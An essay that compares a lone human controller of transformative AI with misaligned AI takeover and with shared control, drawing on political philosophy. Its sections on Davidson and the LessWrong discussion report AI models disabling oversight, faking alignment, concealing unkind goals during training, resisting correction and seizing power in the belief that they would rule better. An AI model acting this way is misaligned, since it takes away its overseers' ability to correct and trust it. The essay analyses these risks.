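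Commodus ruled alone for 12 years, until his mistress Marcia and his chamberlain Eclectus learned that he planned to kill them. Marcia poisoned his wine, and an athlete then strangled him (Herodian 1.17). His successor, Pertinax, tried to restore order, but the imperial guard murdered him within three months, and years of civil war followed. So Rome could get rid of a bad emperor, but only when frightened people close to him risked their lives, and killing him did nothing to restrain the next one. Gibbon makes the same complaint about the plots against Caligula, Nero and Domitian. If a ruler's guards and servants were AIs, even this crude remedy would disappear.

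A single controller of the whole world would also leave its enemies nowhere to go. Gibbon observed that in the Europe of his own day, someone who offended one king could flee to another, whereas the Roman empire covered so much of the known world that it became a prison for the emperor's enemies.

A good emperor could choose and educate his heir but couldn't bind him, because the heir could cancel any rule the emperor left behind. A transformative AI might solve that problem by enforcing a ruler's wishes after his death, whatever his heir wanted. But Marcus Aurelius accepted slavery, so if he had used such an AI to bind Commodus and later emperors to his own values, he might have preserved slavery along with his sense of duty.

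### How the chance of removal changes the odds

A simple calculation shows why the starting ruler's character matters less as time passes. Suppose good rule has a 5% chance of turning bad in each century, whether because the ruler changes or because a worse one takes over. If nobody can end bad rule once it starts, the chance that it has started within twenty centuries is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Now suppose people have a 50% chance of ending bad rule in each century, and good rule then returns. In the long run, changes from good to bad must be as common as changes back. If *p* is the share of centuries under bad rule, then:

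0.05 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 × *p*

This gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. The table shows the chance of living under bad rule after different lengths of time.

| Centuries | Starts good, bad rule is permanent | Starts good, bad rule can end | Starts bad, bad rule can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 9% | 11% |
| 20 | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 9% |

After twenty centuries, a society that started with a bad ruler and could remove him is much safer than one that started with a good ruler it couldn't remove. In the second society, better character mostly delays the danger. If the risk of the ruler turning bad is 5% a century, the chance that it has happened reaches 64% after twenty centuries. If the risk is 1%, reaching 64% takes about a hundred centuries.

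All of these rates are invented, and assuming a constant risk may overstate the danger of permanent rule, since the methods that could preserve a tyrant's goals could also preserve a kind person's. If the 5% risk halved every century, the chance that rule ever turned bad would level off at about 10%, and permanent rule by someone good would be roughly as safe as the alternative. This is the strongest argument for entrenching a good controller, but it works only if we know that the controller is good. A mistake about that, or a moral error the controller shares with everyone else, would last just as long as the good goals would.

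Making rulers easier to remove may also let worse people compete to replace them. If that raised the risk of good rule turning bad from 5% to 20% a century, bad rulers would be in power about 29% of the time in the long run. The permanent ruler would then be the better choice for about the first six centuries. Even the 50% chance of removal per century is low by the standards of any working democracy, because bad rule would last two centuries on average.

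### Mill's argument against the good despot

The case so far depends on the ruler, or a successor, going wrong. John Stuart Mill thought absolute rule would harm people even if the ruler stayed good. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he attacked the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if we could be sure of a good despot.

Mill first pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, because he would need to know how every official in every district was behaving, and a king has only 24 hours in a day. A transformative AI could largely solve this problem. But Mill was willing to grant for the sake of argument that a despot could see everything, because his deeper objection was about what sort of people would live under such a ruler.

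Few people think hard about questions they can't influence. If a despot settles all public matters, his subjects will stop learning about them, and then stop caring. Mill thought their concern for one another would shrink too, because people come to care about their country by doing things for it. They would be left with their private comforts and amusements.

A despot could try to avoid this by allowing a free press and elected councils. Mill replied that the public would then form its own opinions, and sooner or later most people would oppose something the despot wanted. If he always gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he suppressed the opposition, he would undo the freedom he had granted. Educating people wouldn't help, because people who learn to think for themselves tend to want control of their own affairs.

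For Mill, a good despot could therefore do more lasting damage than a bad one. He believed that the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans too passive to resist his cruel successor, Tiberius. In terms of the calculation above, kind rule would lower the chance of ending bad rule later. (If machines did all the enforcing, though, a braver population might not have much more success.)

Mill allowed for temporary dictators in an emergency, provided they used their power to remove whatever kept the people from being free. One of his examples was Solon, who rewrote the laws of Athens and then left the city. Someone might defend a controller of transformative AI on the same grounds, but only if the controller could be forced or trusted to give up power.

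People seem to recover from despotism better than Mill feared, which weakens his argument. Spain spent 36 years under Francisco Franco, and Spaniards approved a democratic constitution three years after he died. Taiwan and South Korea also became stable democracies after decades of authoritarian rule. People in all three countries had evidently kept the ability to govern themselves. Mill could answer that these regimes were not benevolent or long-lasting enough to test his claim, and that their subjects could see freer countries abroad. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves him with little evidence beyond Rome.

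People can also develop their abilities outside politics. Someone with plenty of free time under a generous controller might study, run a theatre or raise children. Many citizens of democracies do little more for their country than vote every few years. Mill's argument is more convincing about the skills people need to govern together than about their minds in general. Those skills would matter a great deal if the controller ever failed the people.

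### Pettit on living by someone's permission

The philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that would hold even if everyone stayed clever and public-spirited. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he defines a person as dominated in a choice if somebody else has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or threatening any of these. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs.

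His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks freely, but only because the employer allows it. The ancient Romans regarded a slave as unfree no matter how much his master let him do. Under a kind controller with unchecked power, everyone on Earth would be in that position.

Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. IEET's *Freedom* explains his argument with an example from Mary Wollstonecraft, who wrote about wives whose husbands had legal power over them. If freedom only meant that nobody interfered, a wife could make herself free by charming her husband until he never wanted to stop her, which Pettit thinks is absurd. Billions of people would have the same reason to flatter whoever controlled a transformative AI.

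The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit is worrying about a harm that exists only in some other possible world, where the master behaves badly. Pettit answers that the master's power is a fact about this world. He says you are dominated now if somebody already has the power to interfere with you, but not if somebody might acquire that power one day, even if interference is equally unlikely in both cases.

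Kolodny and Thomas Simpson also argue that domination in this sense would be inescapable, because your neighbours could always band together against you, and a people able to check its government could presumably oppress you too. Pettit replies that people who have never organised, and don't know they could succeed, are not yet an agent with power over anyone. He compares citizens checking a government to a team of lifeguards, who have agreed plans for a few situations but can't decide together to do whatever they like. A hostile majority is still a danger, and Pettit accepts that a group can dominate if it knows its members will back one another. But a sole controller is very different, since they would already know about their power and wouldn't need anyone's agreement to use it.

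Other people would reject the whole approach because they think only results count. They would say that two worlds are equally good if everyone lives exactly the same healthy, interesting life in both, even if a controller in one of them could take it all away but never does, because a power that nobody uses makes no one's life worse. The objection is even stronger if the controller has done a lot of good. A mother whose child would otherwise have died of malaria might sensibly prefer a kind master to none, and Pettit's definition of domination doesn't specify how much freedom is worth giving up for a child's life.

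But the controller in the example never abuses their power, and nobody choosing a real controller could know that in advance. Someone who cared only about results would have to consider the chance that the controller would rule badly and how long the bad rule would last. They might accept ten years of unchecked control to end malaria, but they would want a reliable way to end that control afterward.

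## A flawed human controller compared with the alternatives

Whether ten years under one person's control is worth accepting depends on the alternative. A controller who seems unacceptable compared with a working democracy might seem much better than human extinction or an AI pursuing goals that nobody chose. People who disagree about whether minimal decency is enough are sometimes comparing the same ruler with different alternatives.

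### Extinction or an empty future

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka prefers almost any human controller to an empty future, and objects to people who would make an empty future much more likely just to keep someone they dislike out of power. Thane Ruthenis, who raised the case of the zealot and his hell, disagrees and ranks "Putin gets AGI" as worse than extinction.

They disagree partly about how likely such a ruler is to want suffering after reflection. But people who agreed about the odds could still disagree about the choice, because some give extreme suffering much more weight than others. Let a good future count as 1 and extinction as 0. If *p* is the chance that the controller is a sadist and *v* is the value of the future a sadist would create, the gamble is exactly as good as extinction when:

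(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *v* = 0

With a 10% risk, the gamble breaks even when *v* is −9. With a 1% risk, it breaks even at −99, which matches the earlier example of picking a controller at random. Habryka guesses there is a 3% chance that Putin has a taste for torture, which puts the break-even point at about −32. Someone who accepted that guess should prefer Putin to extinction if they thought a sadist's future would be ten times as bad as a good future is good, but should prefer extinction if they thought it would be a hundred times as bad.

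The formula assumes that everyone who isn't a sadist would create a good future, which is too generous. If 10% of possible controllers were sadists and another 20% were indifferent people who would create futures worth nothing, the break-even value would be −7 instead of −9.

Counting extinction as 0 may err in the other direction, because it leaves out the deaths of about eight billion people, most of whom want to live. If their deaths made extinction worth −1, a 10% risk of a sadist would be as bad as extinction if the sadist's rule were worth −19.

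Some people doubt that any amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which a single person was tortured for as long as physics allowed. The commenter was less sure about the case of people who already exist, and would accept the risk if civilisation as a whole would choose it without knowing who the victims would be.

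Habryka thinks some number of happy lives must outweigh one tortured person, so the question is how many. He asked another commenter to imagine a wonderful life interrupted by a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. The commenter replied that this comparison assumes both that endless torture is just many brief moments added together and that one person's happiness can compensate for another's pain. The objection is reasonable, because someone might accept a moment of agony for the sake of their own long life and still think it wrong to impose endless agony on someone else.

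### Davidson's case that an AI might rule better

A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its designers intended, could take control instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a tension between this risk and the risk from human controllers. A misaligned AI might seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. Alignment would make that less likely, but it would also let whoever controlled the AI use it to dominate everyone else, and they think no human can plausibly be trusted with so much power.

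Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, questions the common assumption that a human tyrant would be better than a misaligned AI. He argues that evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that people still gain from selfishness during their lives. Developers, by contrast, reward AI models for being kind, honest and helpful, and can watch them much more closely than a society watches its members. Davidson thought the models of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient than people, and he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

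The comparison should be between a human who has seized power and an AI that has seized power, not between a random human and a random AI. The human is probably worse than the average human, and the AI is probably worse than the average AI. This could count more heavily against the AI, because we know less about what goals future AI systems will have.

Suppose we could score the values of humans and AI systems on a single scale, where higher is better, and each group's scores followed a bell curve. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. The AI systems that seized power would be worse on average than the humans who did, even though AI systems are better overall, because their values vary more.

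Davidson makes this point with a graph, though he says its cut-off is not quite the right way to think about it. Whether someone seizes power depends more on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI might sincerely want people to flourish and conclude that it could run the world better than they do. Its takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make it accept human correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to make it kind. Davidson also doubts that an AI's goals would be completely alien, because he thinks humans and AI systems learn similar concepts.

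He thinks the people most likely to seize power are self-obsessed and callous. Like Habryka, he accepts that they might behave better once they were secure. But humans can be sadistic or vengeful, and he thinks these traits are much less likely in an AI. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with meaningless objects might kill everyone who got in its way, but it would have no reason to keep them alive in pain.

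Davidson also counts competence as an advantage of the AI. A human ruler might make a disastrous mistake in a contest of threats, for instance, although one who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

Davidson's main doubt is that developers may train future systems less by rewarding kindness and more on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software or doing AI research. That could give an AI a strong drive to use resources well or to finish before a deadline, and neither drive would lead to a good future by itself. Davidson thinks such an AI might waste much of the future but would probably still care somewhat about people. He suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company, where it would have to treat colleagues and customers well, instead of having it work alone. He calls the piece a rough research note and says only that he is "leaning towards" thinking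 an AI takeover would be less bad.

### Whether an AI's kindness would last

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought the argument held if alignment was easy but not if it was hard. He would have accepted it if developers had only trained models to predict text and added a small amount of training for good behaviour. But he expected developers to reward results much more heavily, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model, and thought this would make AI values harder to control.

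Another commenter argued that trainers can't use rewards to tell a kind AI from a sufficiently clever unkind one, because both would behave perfectly during training. The unkind AI would know that misbehaving could prevent it from pursuing its own goals. A dishonest candidate for control has the same reason to hide their character from examiners.

Somebody replied that if an AI plays a kind character in every situation that matters, it makes no sense to call the kindness an act. That seems true, but no AI has been in the situation of having just taken over the world. One participant guessed that the AI model Claude was more altruistic than the median Western person in simulated experiments, and that most other models were about the same as people or slightly worse, but added that the models had no money to gain or lose. We haven't observed a human with absolute power over the whole world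 either, so this uncertainty affects both sides of the comparison.

Training can also teach an AI something other than what its developers meant. In one well-known example, a system meant to identify tumours had learned to identify measuring rulers instead. A commenter expected such mistakes to become harder to recognise in more complex systems, and therefore thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, including a tyrant's wish to make everyone cower.

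Another commenter objected that a dictator could replace people with AI companions who were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. He or she thought Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed anyone's cooperation. The first commenter replied that even then, the survivors might eventually build a better world, which would be impossible after extinction.

Several participants agreed that a human tyranny would be easier to recover from than an AI one, since humans die and sometimes change their minds. Someone replied that a human ruler would ask an AI how to entrench their power, which would remove most of that advantage. The only advantage left would be the chance that the ruler changes their mind.

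### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 adds

Davidson based his view of AI models as kind mostly on how they behaved in early 2025. By June, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung could cite studies in which models tried to disable the mechanisms overseeing them, or acted as if they shared their trainers' aims when they did not. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not accurately show how it reached its decision.

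In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had missed its agents accessing US government websites. This weakens a different part of Davidson's argument, in which he expected developers to monitor their systems closely enough to catch bad behaviour. A company that misses what its agents are doing can't reliably reward them only for behaving well.

These cases make a takeover seem more likely, but they provide little evidence about how bad it would be, and they don't show that the models are cruel. On Davidson's hopeful account, an AI could be kind and still refuse to accept limits or correction. The cases fit that account, but they also fit Hubinger's fear that rewarding results will produce systems with bad goals.

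Whether a human or an AI would be the better ruler depends a great deal on the human. A sadist would probably be worse than almost any AI that didn't share the sadism. A person with real goodwill towards everyone seems a better choice than an AI whose goals nobody understands. An indifferent person has much less of an advantage over a misaligned AI, because either might remove people who were in the way.

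### How shared control compares

If people can keep sharing control, a lone ruler is worth choosing only if that outcome is much better than extinction. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives one reason to prefer shared control even when most people are selfish. In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves, which only that owner values, or with happy civilisations, which all the owners value. Every owner values their own copies a thousand times as much as an equal number of happy civilisations, and neither becomes less valuable to them as they get more of it.

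Suppose a million people each control one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much as a galaxy of copies of themselves. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of happy civilisations, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

A sole controller with the same preferences would have nobody to make that agreement with, and would fill all million galaxies with copies of themselves. Slight goodwill can therefore produce a good future when a million people share power, even though it achieves nothing in one person whose selfish wants have no limit.

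The agreement is hard to enforce because each owner would most like to keep making copies while everyone else contributes. Forethought thinks a government that can tax people is the most proven way to prevent such free-riding. The result also depends on which preferences people share, since a million people who all enjoyed cruelty could cooperate on that too. Under some plausible assumptions about people's preferences, spreading power more widely would reduce spending on shared goals.

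Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many people should share power. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the right values and is determined to devote most of their resources to them. A randomly chosen sole controller has a 0.01% chance of being such a person, while a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. If most of the others care little about distant galaxies, that person could trade for many of them while giving up little, and do a great deal of good.

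A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do this and has the means, the chance that the group includes such a person is about 1% with 10,000 people and 63% with a million. In the article's models, which account for several such effects, the best group size is roughly 10,000 to a million people, though its author guesses that the best size overall is larger.

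Those figures depend on guesses about how common each type of person is. They also assume that the people sharing power differ as much as randomly chosen humans do, but a group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. It seems safer to accept the article's more modest claim that moving from one ruler to tens or hundreds of people who really disagree could bring most of the benefits of argument, because a lone ruler may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on that ruler.

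The following order, from best to worst, seems the most plausible, though the middle places are very uncertain.

| Outcome | Compared with extinction | What could change its place |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control among people who can cooperate | Better | A war, or one person able to destroy everything |
| One controller with some goodwill towards everyone | Better | Moral mistakes that become permanent |
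| A misaligned AI | Anywhere from much better to extinction itself | Whether any kindness survives its training |
| One indifferent controller | Little better for people the controller has no use for | Whether survivors can regain control |
| One sadistic controller | Probably worse | Whether the cruelty stays limited to a few victims |

The break-even point changes a great deal when the alternative is shared control rather than extinction. Suppose shared control is worth 0.8, after allowing for wars and other failures. A 10% risk of a sadist is then acceptable only if the sadist's future is no worse than −1, compared with −9 when the alternative is extinction. With a 1% risk, the limit is −19 instead of −99. Giving control to the same person can therefore be a better bet than extinction but a much worse one than shared control by a functioning group of governments.

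### Whether fear of a rival justifies haste

Habryka was partly answering people who say that the US must build AI before China builds one aligned to Xi Jinping's values, even if slowing down would make both countries safer. He thinks they exaggerate how bad a rival's victory would be and pay too little attention to the chance that nobody wins.

A simple example shows how much depends on that judgement. Two countries in a race are equally likely to win if they move at the same pace. The chance that a misaligned AI takes over is 15% if both are careful and 40% if either hurries. A country that hurries alone always beats its rival unless the AI takes over. The first country values a future under its own leader at 1 and an AI takeover at 0.

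| Value of a future under the rival's leader | Both are careful | Only the first country hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first country has no reason to hurry if the rival's leader would create a future nearly as good as its own leader would. If it thinks the rival's victory would be no better than extinction, hurrying looks attractive. But the rival may reason the same way, and if both hurry, the first country's expected result falls from 0.43 to 0.30. In this example, the first country does better if both are cautious than if both hurry, unless it thinks the rival's victory would be at least as bad as its own would be good.

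The numbers are invented, and a careful country has to be able to tell whether its rival is being careful too. Still, fear alone is a poor reason to rush, because it makes racing look better only if the other side doesn't respond, and frightened governments usually do.

The example also gives the first country's own leader a perfect score, which is a mistake people are likely to make. *Notes on dynamism power and virtue* warns that we often expect ourselves and our allies to use greater power more responsibly than we would. If a future under either leader is worth 0.5, it makes no difference which one wins, and haste only raises the chance of an AI takeover.

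If everyone announces in advance that almost any human who wins the race is good enough, ambitious people will have less reason to hold back. The race will also favour leaders willing to impose a 40% risk of catastrophe on everyone else.

That danger motivates Habryka's idea of committing to destroy everything rather than reward such leaders. He would apply it only to people whose race for power had made disaster more likely, and says we should worry much less about a bad person who ends up in charge through nobody's particular fault. The threat might deter a racer who believed it. But carrying it out would kill the people it was meant to protect, and anyone who shared Habryka's view of Putin would have a strong reason not to follow through. It would also be terrible to carry out the threat because of mistaken intelligence about who had been reckless.

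Making victory less valuable would be a less drastic deterrent. One commenter on Habryka's post suggested building AI systems to act on agreed virtues instead of any controller's instructions. A thief or a reckless leader would gain less from seizing such a system, and rival countries could choose the virtues together. But if developers got the virtues wrong, the system might not let them correct it, which is a large part of why Herd prefers AI that follows instructions.

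If developers build instruction-following AI anyway, they need to stop people from stealing it. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's argument pointed out that a company might refuse to use a powerful model because it seemed unsafe, but fail to protect the files needed to run it. Control could then pass to whoever was most willing and able to break in. A country that had hurried to develop the technology to keep it from a rival might end up supplying it to whoever stole it.

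## Dividing and checking control: the case, the costs and the arrangements of 2026

Sharing control of a transformative AI may be better than giving it to one person, but a badly designed arrangement can be more dangerous than a single controller. Earlier political writers studied this problem in kings and parliaments, and some of them started from the premise that nobody's character should be relied on.

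### Planning for knaves

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only about private interest. He wrote that people whose only protection is the goodwill of their rulers have no protection at all.

Hume held that in politics everyone must be supposed a knave, but he found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He explained it by how people behave in groups. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will do it for his party, because his own side will approve and he soon learns to ignore his opponents. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if most members follow their own interests, the assembly acts as if it had no honest members.

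Hume could therefore have accepted Herd's guess that 99% of people wish others well and still refused to base a government on it. He wanted to know what protects everyone else if an estimate like Herd's, of how a controller would probably behave, is wrong.

James Madison proposed in *The Federalist 51* (1788) to create such protection by giving the members of each branch of government the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who defends the Senate's powers out of vanity protects the public about as well as one who does it on principle.

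This works only if the branches are independent. Madison thought the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and shouldn't depend on the other branch for their pay. He made an exception for choosing judges, because they need special qualifications. Judges also keep their posts permanently, so they soon stop feeling indebted to whoever appointed them.

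Madison also considered whether a ruler independent of society, such as a hereditary king, could protect minorities from the majority. He thought this protection was precarious, because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against everybody. The same objection applies to the hope that a kind controller would look after people whom voters neglect.

One objection is that treating people as knaves may make them behave like knaves. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A controller might likewise treat passing an audit as permission to do anything the auditors hadn't looked at. This is a reason to be careful with audits but a weak objection to letting others refuse or dismiss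 the controller, since a controller who is refused or dismissed can't accept a penalty and carry on.

More seriously, checks mostly protect the people who hold them. Enslaved Americans had no vote in any branch of Madison's government, so nobody's ambition protected them, and the country took 77 years and a civil war to free them. Britain's Parliament, which faced much weaker checks, abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The comparison is partly unfair, because slave-owners had far more power in American politics than in British. But animals and digital minds would also have no vote, however well people divided control among themselves.

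### How to get rid of a bad controller

The philosopher Karl Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, complained that political thinkers from Plato to Marx had been wrong to ask who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how people could get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, and how to stop them from doing too much harm. He defended democracy on the ground that a majority can dismiss the government, without claiming that the majority is usually right.

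The minimal decency threshold is an answer to "Who should rule?", the question Popper wanted to replace. Even if it is the right answer, it doesn't help anyone who discovers too late that the controller falls below the threshold. Popper also objected to benevolent dictatorship because it would take away everyone else's responsibility for public life. Mill and Pettit raise related objections.

Popper mentions the Athenian practice of ostracism, in which citizens voted to banish a leader as a precaution, without a trial. The banished man stayed away for ten years but kept his property. Athenians sometimes unjustly expelled people who had done nothing wrong, but they could remove a leader without having to prove that he was dangerous. Being able to remove whoever controls a transformative AI in the same way would be valuable, since tests of character are so unreliable.

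Popper's and Madison's arguments conflict on one point. Popper disliked proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, whose members can blame one another. Voters then struggle to dismiss anybody, and a small party may decide who governs. He preferred something close to a two-party system, where it is clear which party is responsible and whether it has lost. He probably exaggerated the problem, since voters do replace coalition governments. Still, if five people shared control of an AI in secret, each could claim to have opposed whatever went wrong. A public record of their votes would make that harder.

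A dismissed prime minister loses power because officials, police and soldiers start obeying someone else. If a dismissed controller's AI kept following their instructions, the vote would remove only their title. Popper's solution therefore requires an AI that changes whose orders it follows once the people entitled to remove the controller have done so. The AI must also refuse any order the controller gives before being removed that would change this arrangement.

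### Five people and one AI

Suppose five people share control, and each independently has a 10% chance of being unfit. The chance that all five are fit is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one is unfit. The chance that three or more are unfit is only 0.9%.

How dangerous this is depends on how many of the five have to agree before the AI acts:

| Who must agree | Chance that unfit people can act by themselves | Chance that unfit people can block a good decision |
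|---|---|---|
| A sole controller | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any four | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If each of the five can act alone, the world is about four times as likely to be at the mercy of unfit people as under a sole controller. If at least three must agree, it is less than a tenth as likely as under a sole controller. If all five must agree, harmful action is extremely unlikely, but a single unfit person can stop the AI from curing a disease.

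The figures for the majority rule are probably too optimistic, because an unfit person may persuade or frighten others into voting with them, and people who were fit at the beginning may change. But the comparison between the rules doesn't depend on the 10% figure. If each person had only a 1% chance of being unfit, there would still be about a 5% chance that at least one of five people who could each act alone was unfit, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that a majority of the five were.

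Engineers can build a rule like "any three of five" into the way people gain access to a system. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the password is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The curve is a parabola, and each of the five people receives one point on it. Any three points determine a parabola exactly, so any three people can work out where it crosses the axis. Two people can't, because a parabola through their two points could cross anywhere. (The actual method uses a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing at all about the password.)

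This protects the password but doesn't control what happens after three people have used it. One of them could copy the AI while the system was unlocked, or an engineer with access to the computers could bypass the password. So the people sharing control would also need guards and engineers who answered to all of them, or an AI that did.

### When the holders are alike

The 0.9% figure assumes that each person's fitness is independent of the others', which is unlikely if they chose one another or if the same person chose them all.

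Imagine that a founder picks the five. The founder has a 10% chance of being unfit, and an unfit founder prefers people of the same kind, so each of their choices has a 60% chance of being unfit. Each choice of a fit founder has about a 4.4% chance. Averaged over both kinds of founder, every member of the group still has a 10% chance of being unfit, exactly as before. But the chance of an unfit majority is now:

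(0.1 × 68.3%) + (0.9 × 0.08%) ≈ 6.9%

That is eight times the figure for independent choices and not much better than a sole controller's 10%. An outsider who checked each member separately would notice nothing unusual about the average.

Madison's advice to keep the branches out of one another's appointments was meant to prevent this. The board that Musk described in 2017 would have broken that rule, because new members could join only if nearly all existing members approved. Such a board might begin with a good mixture of people and slowly become a group of friends.

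Independent appointments also can't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as the Roman acceptance of slavery. Madison hoped that a large country with many interests and religions would seldom produce an unjust majority, because people so different could rarely agree except on something fair. His argument is a good reason to choose holders from different countries and ways of life, though that diversity doesn't help when nearly everyone makes the same mistake.

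Hume noticed a further difficulty with balancing one person against a group. How much a British king could do with the crown's powers depended on his ambition, courage and ability, so the same powers could be too great for one king and too small for the next. He thought checks among several assemblies were steadier, because individual differences average out in large bodies. A board facing a single powerful chief executive has the same problem, so the chief executive's character matters even when the board has all the right legal powers.

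### The danger of many separate AIs

Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) warns against spreading control too widely. He imagines that engineers have learned to make AGI follow instructions, and that many people then each control an AGI that can improve itself. Any of them could hide their system, let it become more powerful, and attack before the others were ready. Peaceful people would have reason to fear this and might strike first. Herd thinks governments would probably have to stop AGI from spreading, even though this would leave very few people in charge of it.

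His argument is convincing when people each have their own AI and can act alone. That is the worst arrangement for five holders in the table, and it becomes more dangerous as the group grows. But giving a hundred people a vote on what one AI does doesn't increase the number of people who could start a war.

Something like Herd's few controllers may come about anyway. On 80,000 Hours, Davidson explained that the cost of training leading models already limits the field to a handful of companies. Once a model is trained, serving another customer costs little, which favours a single large supplier. The first company to automate its own research could also pull far ahead of the others within a year. Some people would welcome one central project because it would be easier to protect from spies and wouldn't have to race anyone.

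These may be good reasons to have only a few projects, but having few makes the checks inside each one more important, because fewer outsiders could stop it. Davidson estimates that a leading project could run hundreds of millions of copies of an AI at least as good as the best humans at politics, strategy and hacking. If the project's head secretly diverted 1% of the computing power, that could be like having a million brilliant people planning how to seize power.

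### Good people acting alone

Shared control can go wrong even if nobody is malicious. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one such failure the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take some action alone, whoever most overestimates its benefits will take it.

Suppose five controllers, each with an AI, are considering whether to release a genetically modified mosquito that would wipe out the species that carry malaria. Suppose also that the release would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each controller estimates this value honestly, but with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the mosquito if the estimate is above zero.

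One controller would make that mistake about 16% of the time. With five who can each act alone, the chance that at least one releases the mosquito is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. If three of the five must agree, the chance falls to about 3%. The controllers are equally kind and well informed in each case.

The same errors can block something good. If releasing the mosquito had a true value of +1 and all five had to agree, at least one would wrongly refuse about 58% of the time.

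Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position go along with what the group would decide, for instance by taking a vote. Brave individuals have often been right when the majority was wrong, which is a possible objection to this advice. But the campaigners who exposed Leopold's crimes in the Congo, for example, gave other people information and asked them to act. Letting anyone raise an alarm is much less dangerous than letting anyone release a mosquito, though publishing some information, such as instructions for making a virus, is as hard to undo as a release.

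### Deadlock and delay

In the Polish–Lithuanian parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles saw this as protection against tyranny, but it also let a foreign government paralyse the state by bribing one deputy. By the middle of the eighteenth century, almost no session passed any laws. Poland abandoned the rule in 1791. By then its neighbours had taken part of its territory, and they took the rest within four years.

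Anyone who wants checks on control has to accept that the delays they cause will sometimes kill people too. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if a committee spent six months arguing about a safe and effective cure developed by an AI, about 300,000 people would die in the meantime. A sole controller with some goodwill could have ordered the cure on the first day.

But not every decision needs the same rule. People can stop a vaccination campaign that goes wrong, so it might be reasonable to let any two of the five start one. Releasing a modified species or changing whose orders the AI follows might require four, because nobody may be able to undo either. Madison feared that the holder of an absolute veto would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. A power to delay a decision for a week while others look at it would avoid much of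 the danger of abuse.

Temporary emergency powers are another possible answer. The early Roman republic appointed dictators for up to six months, and they usually gave up the office once they had dealt with the emergency. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held it without that limit, and both had armies loyal to them personally. So a time limit on emergency powers would do very little to restrain an AI's controller unless the AI itself stopped obeying when the time ran out.

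### A bargaining rule that rewards cruelty

Some proposals would share control through bargaining instead of voting. In one version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, an AI would simulate a delegate for each human, and the delegates would try to agree on a future for everybody. If they failed, the AI would pick one delegate at random and let that delegate decide.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals people should give to AI systems, has pointed out that this gives extra bargaining power to people who want to hurt others, even though everyone has an equal chance of being picked.

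A small example shows why. Suppose there are 100 delegates, and 99 of them would each create a world worth 1 to everybody. If the last delegate is merely selfish and would leave the others with nothing, the random choice is worth 0.99 to each of the others on average. They would therefore give up at most 1% of what they have to reach an agreement. Now suppose the last delegate wants to torture everyone else, in a world worth −50 to them. The random choice is then worth:

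(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × −50) = 0.49

The others would now give up as much as 51% to avoid it. The cruel delegate can demand distant galaxies, or the right to punish a few people the others care less about. The more horrible the delegate's wishes are, the more the others will give up.

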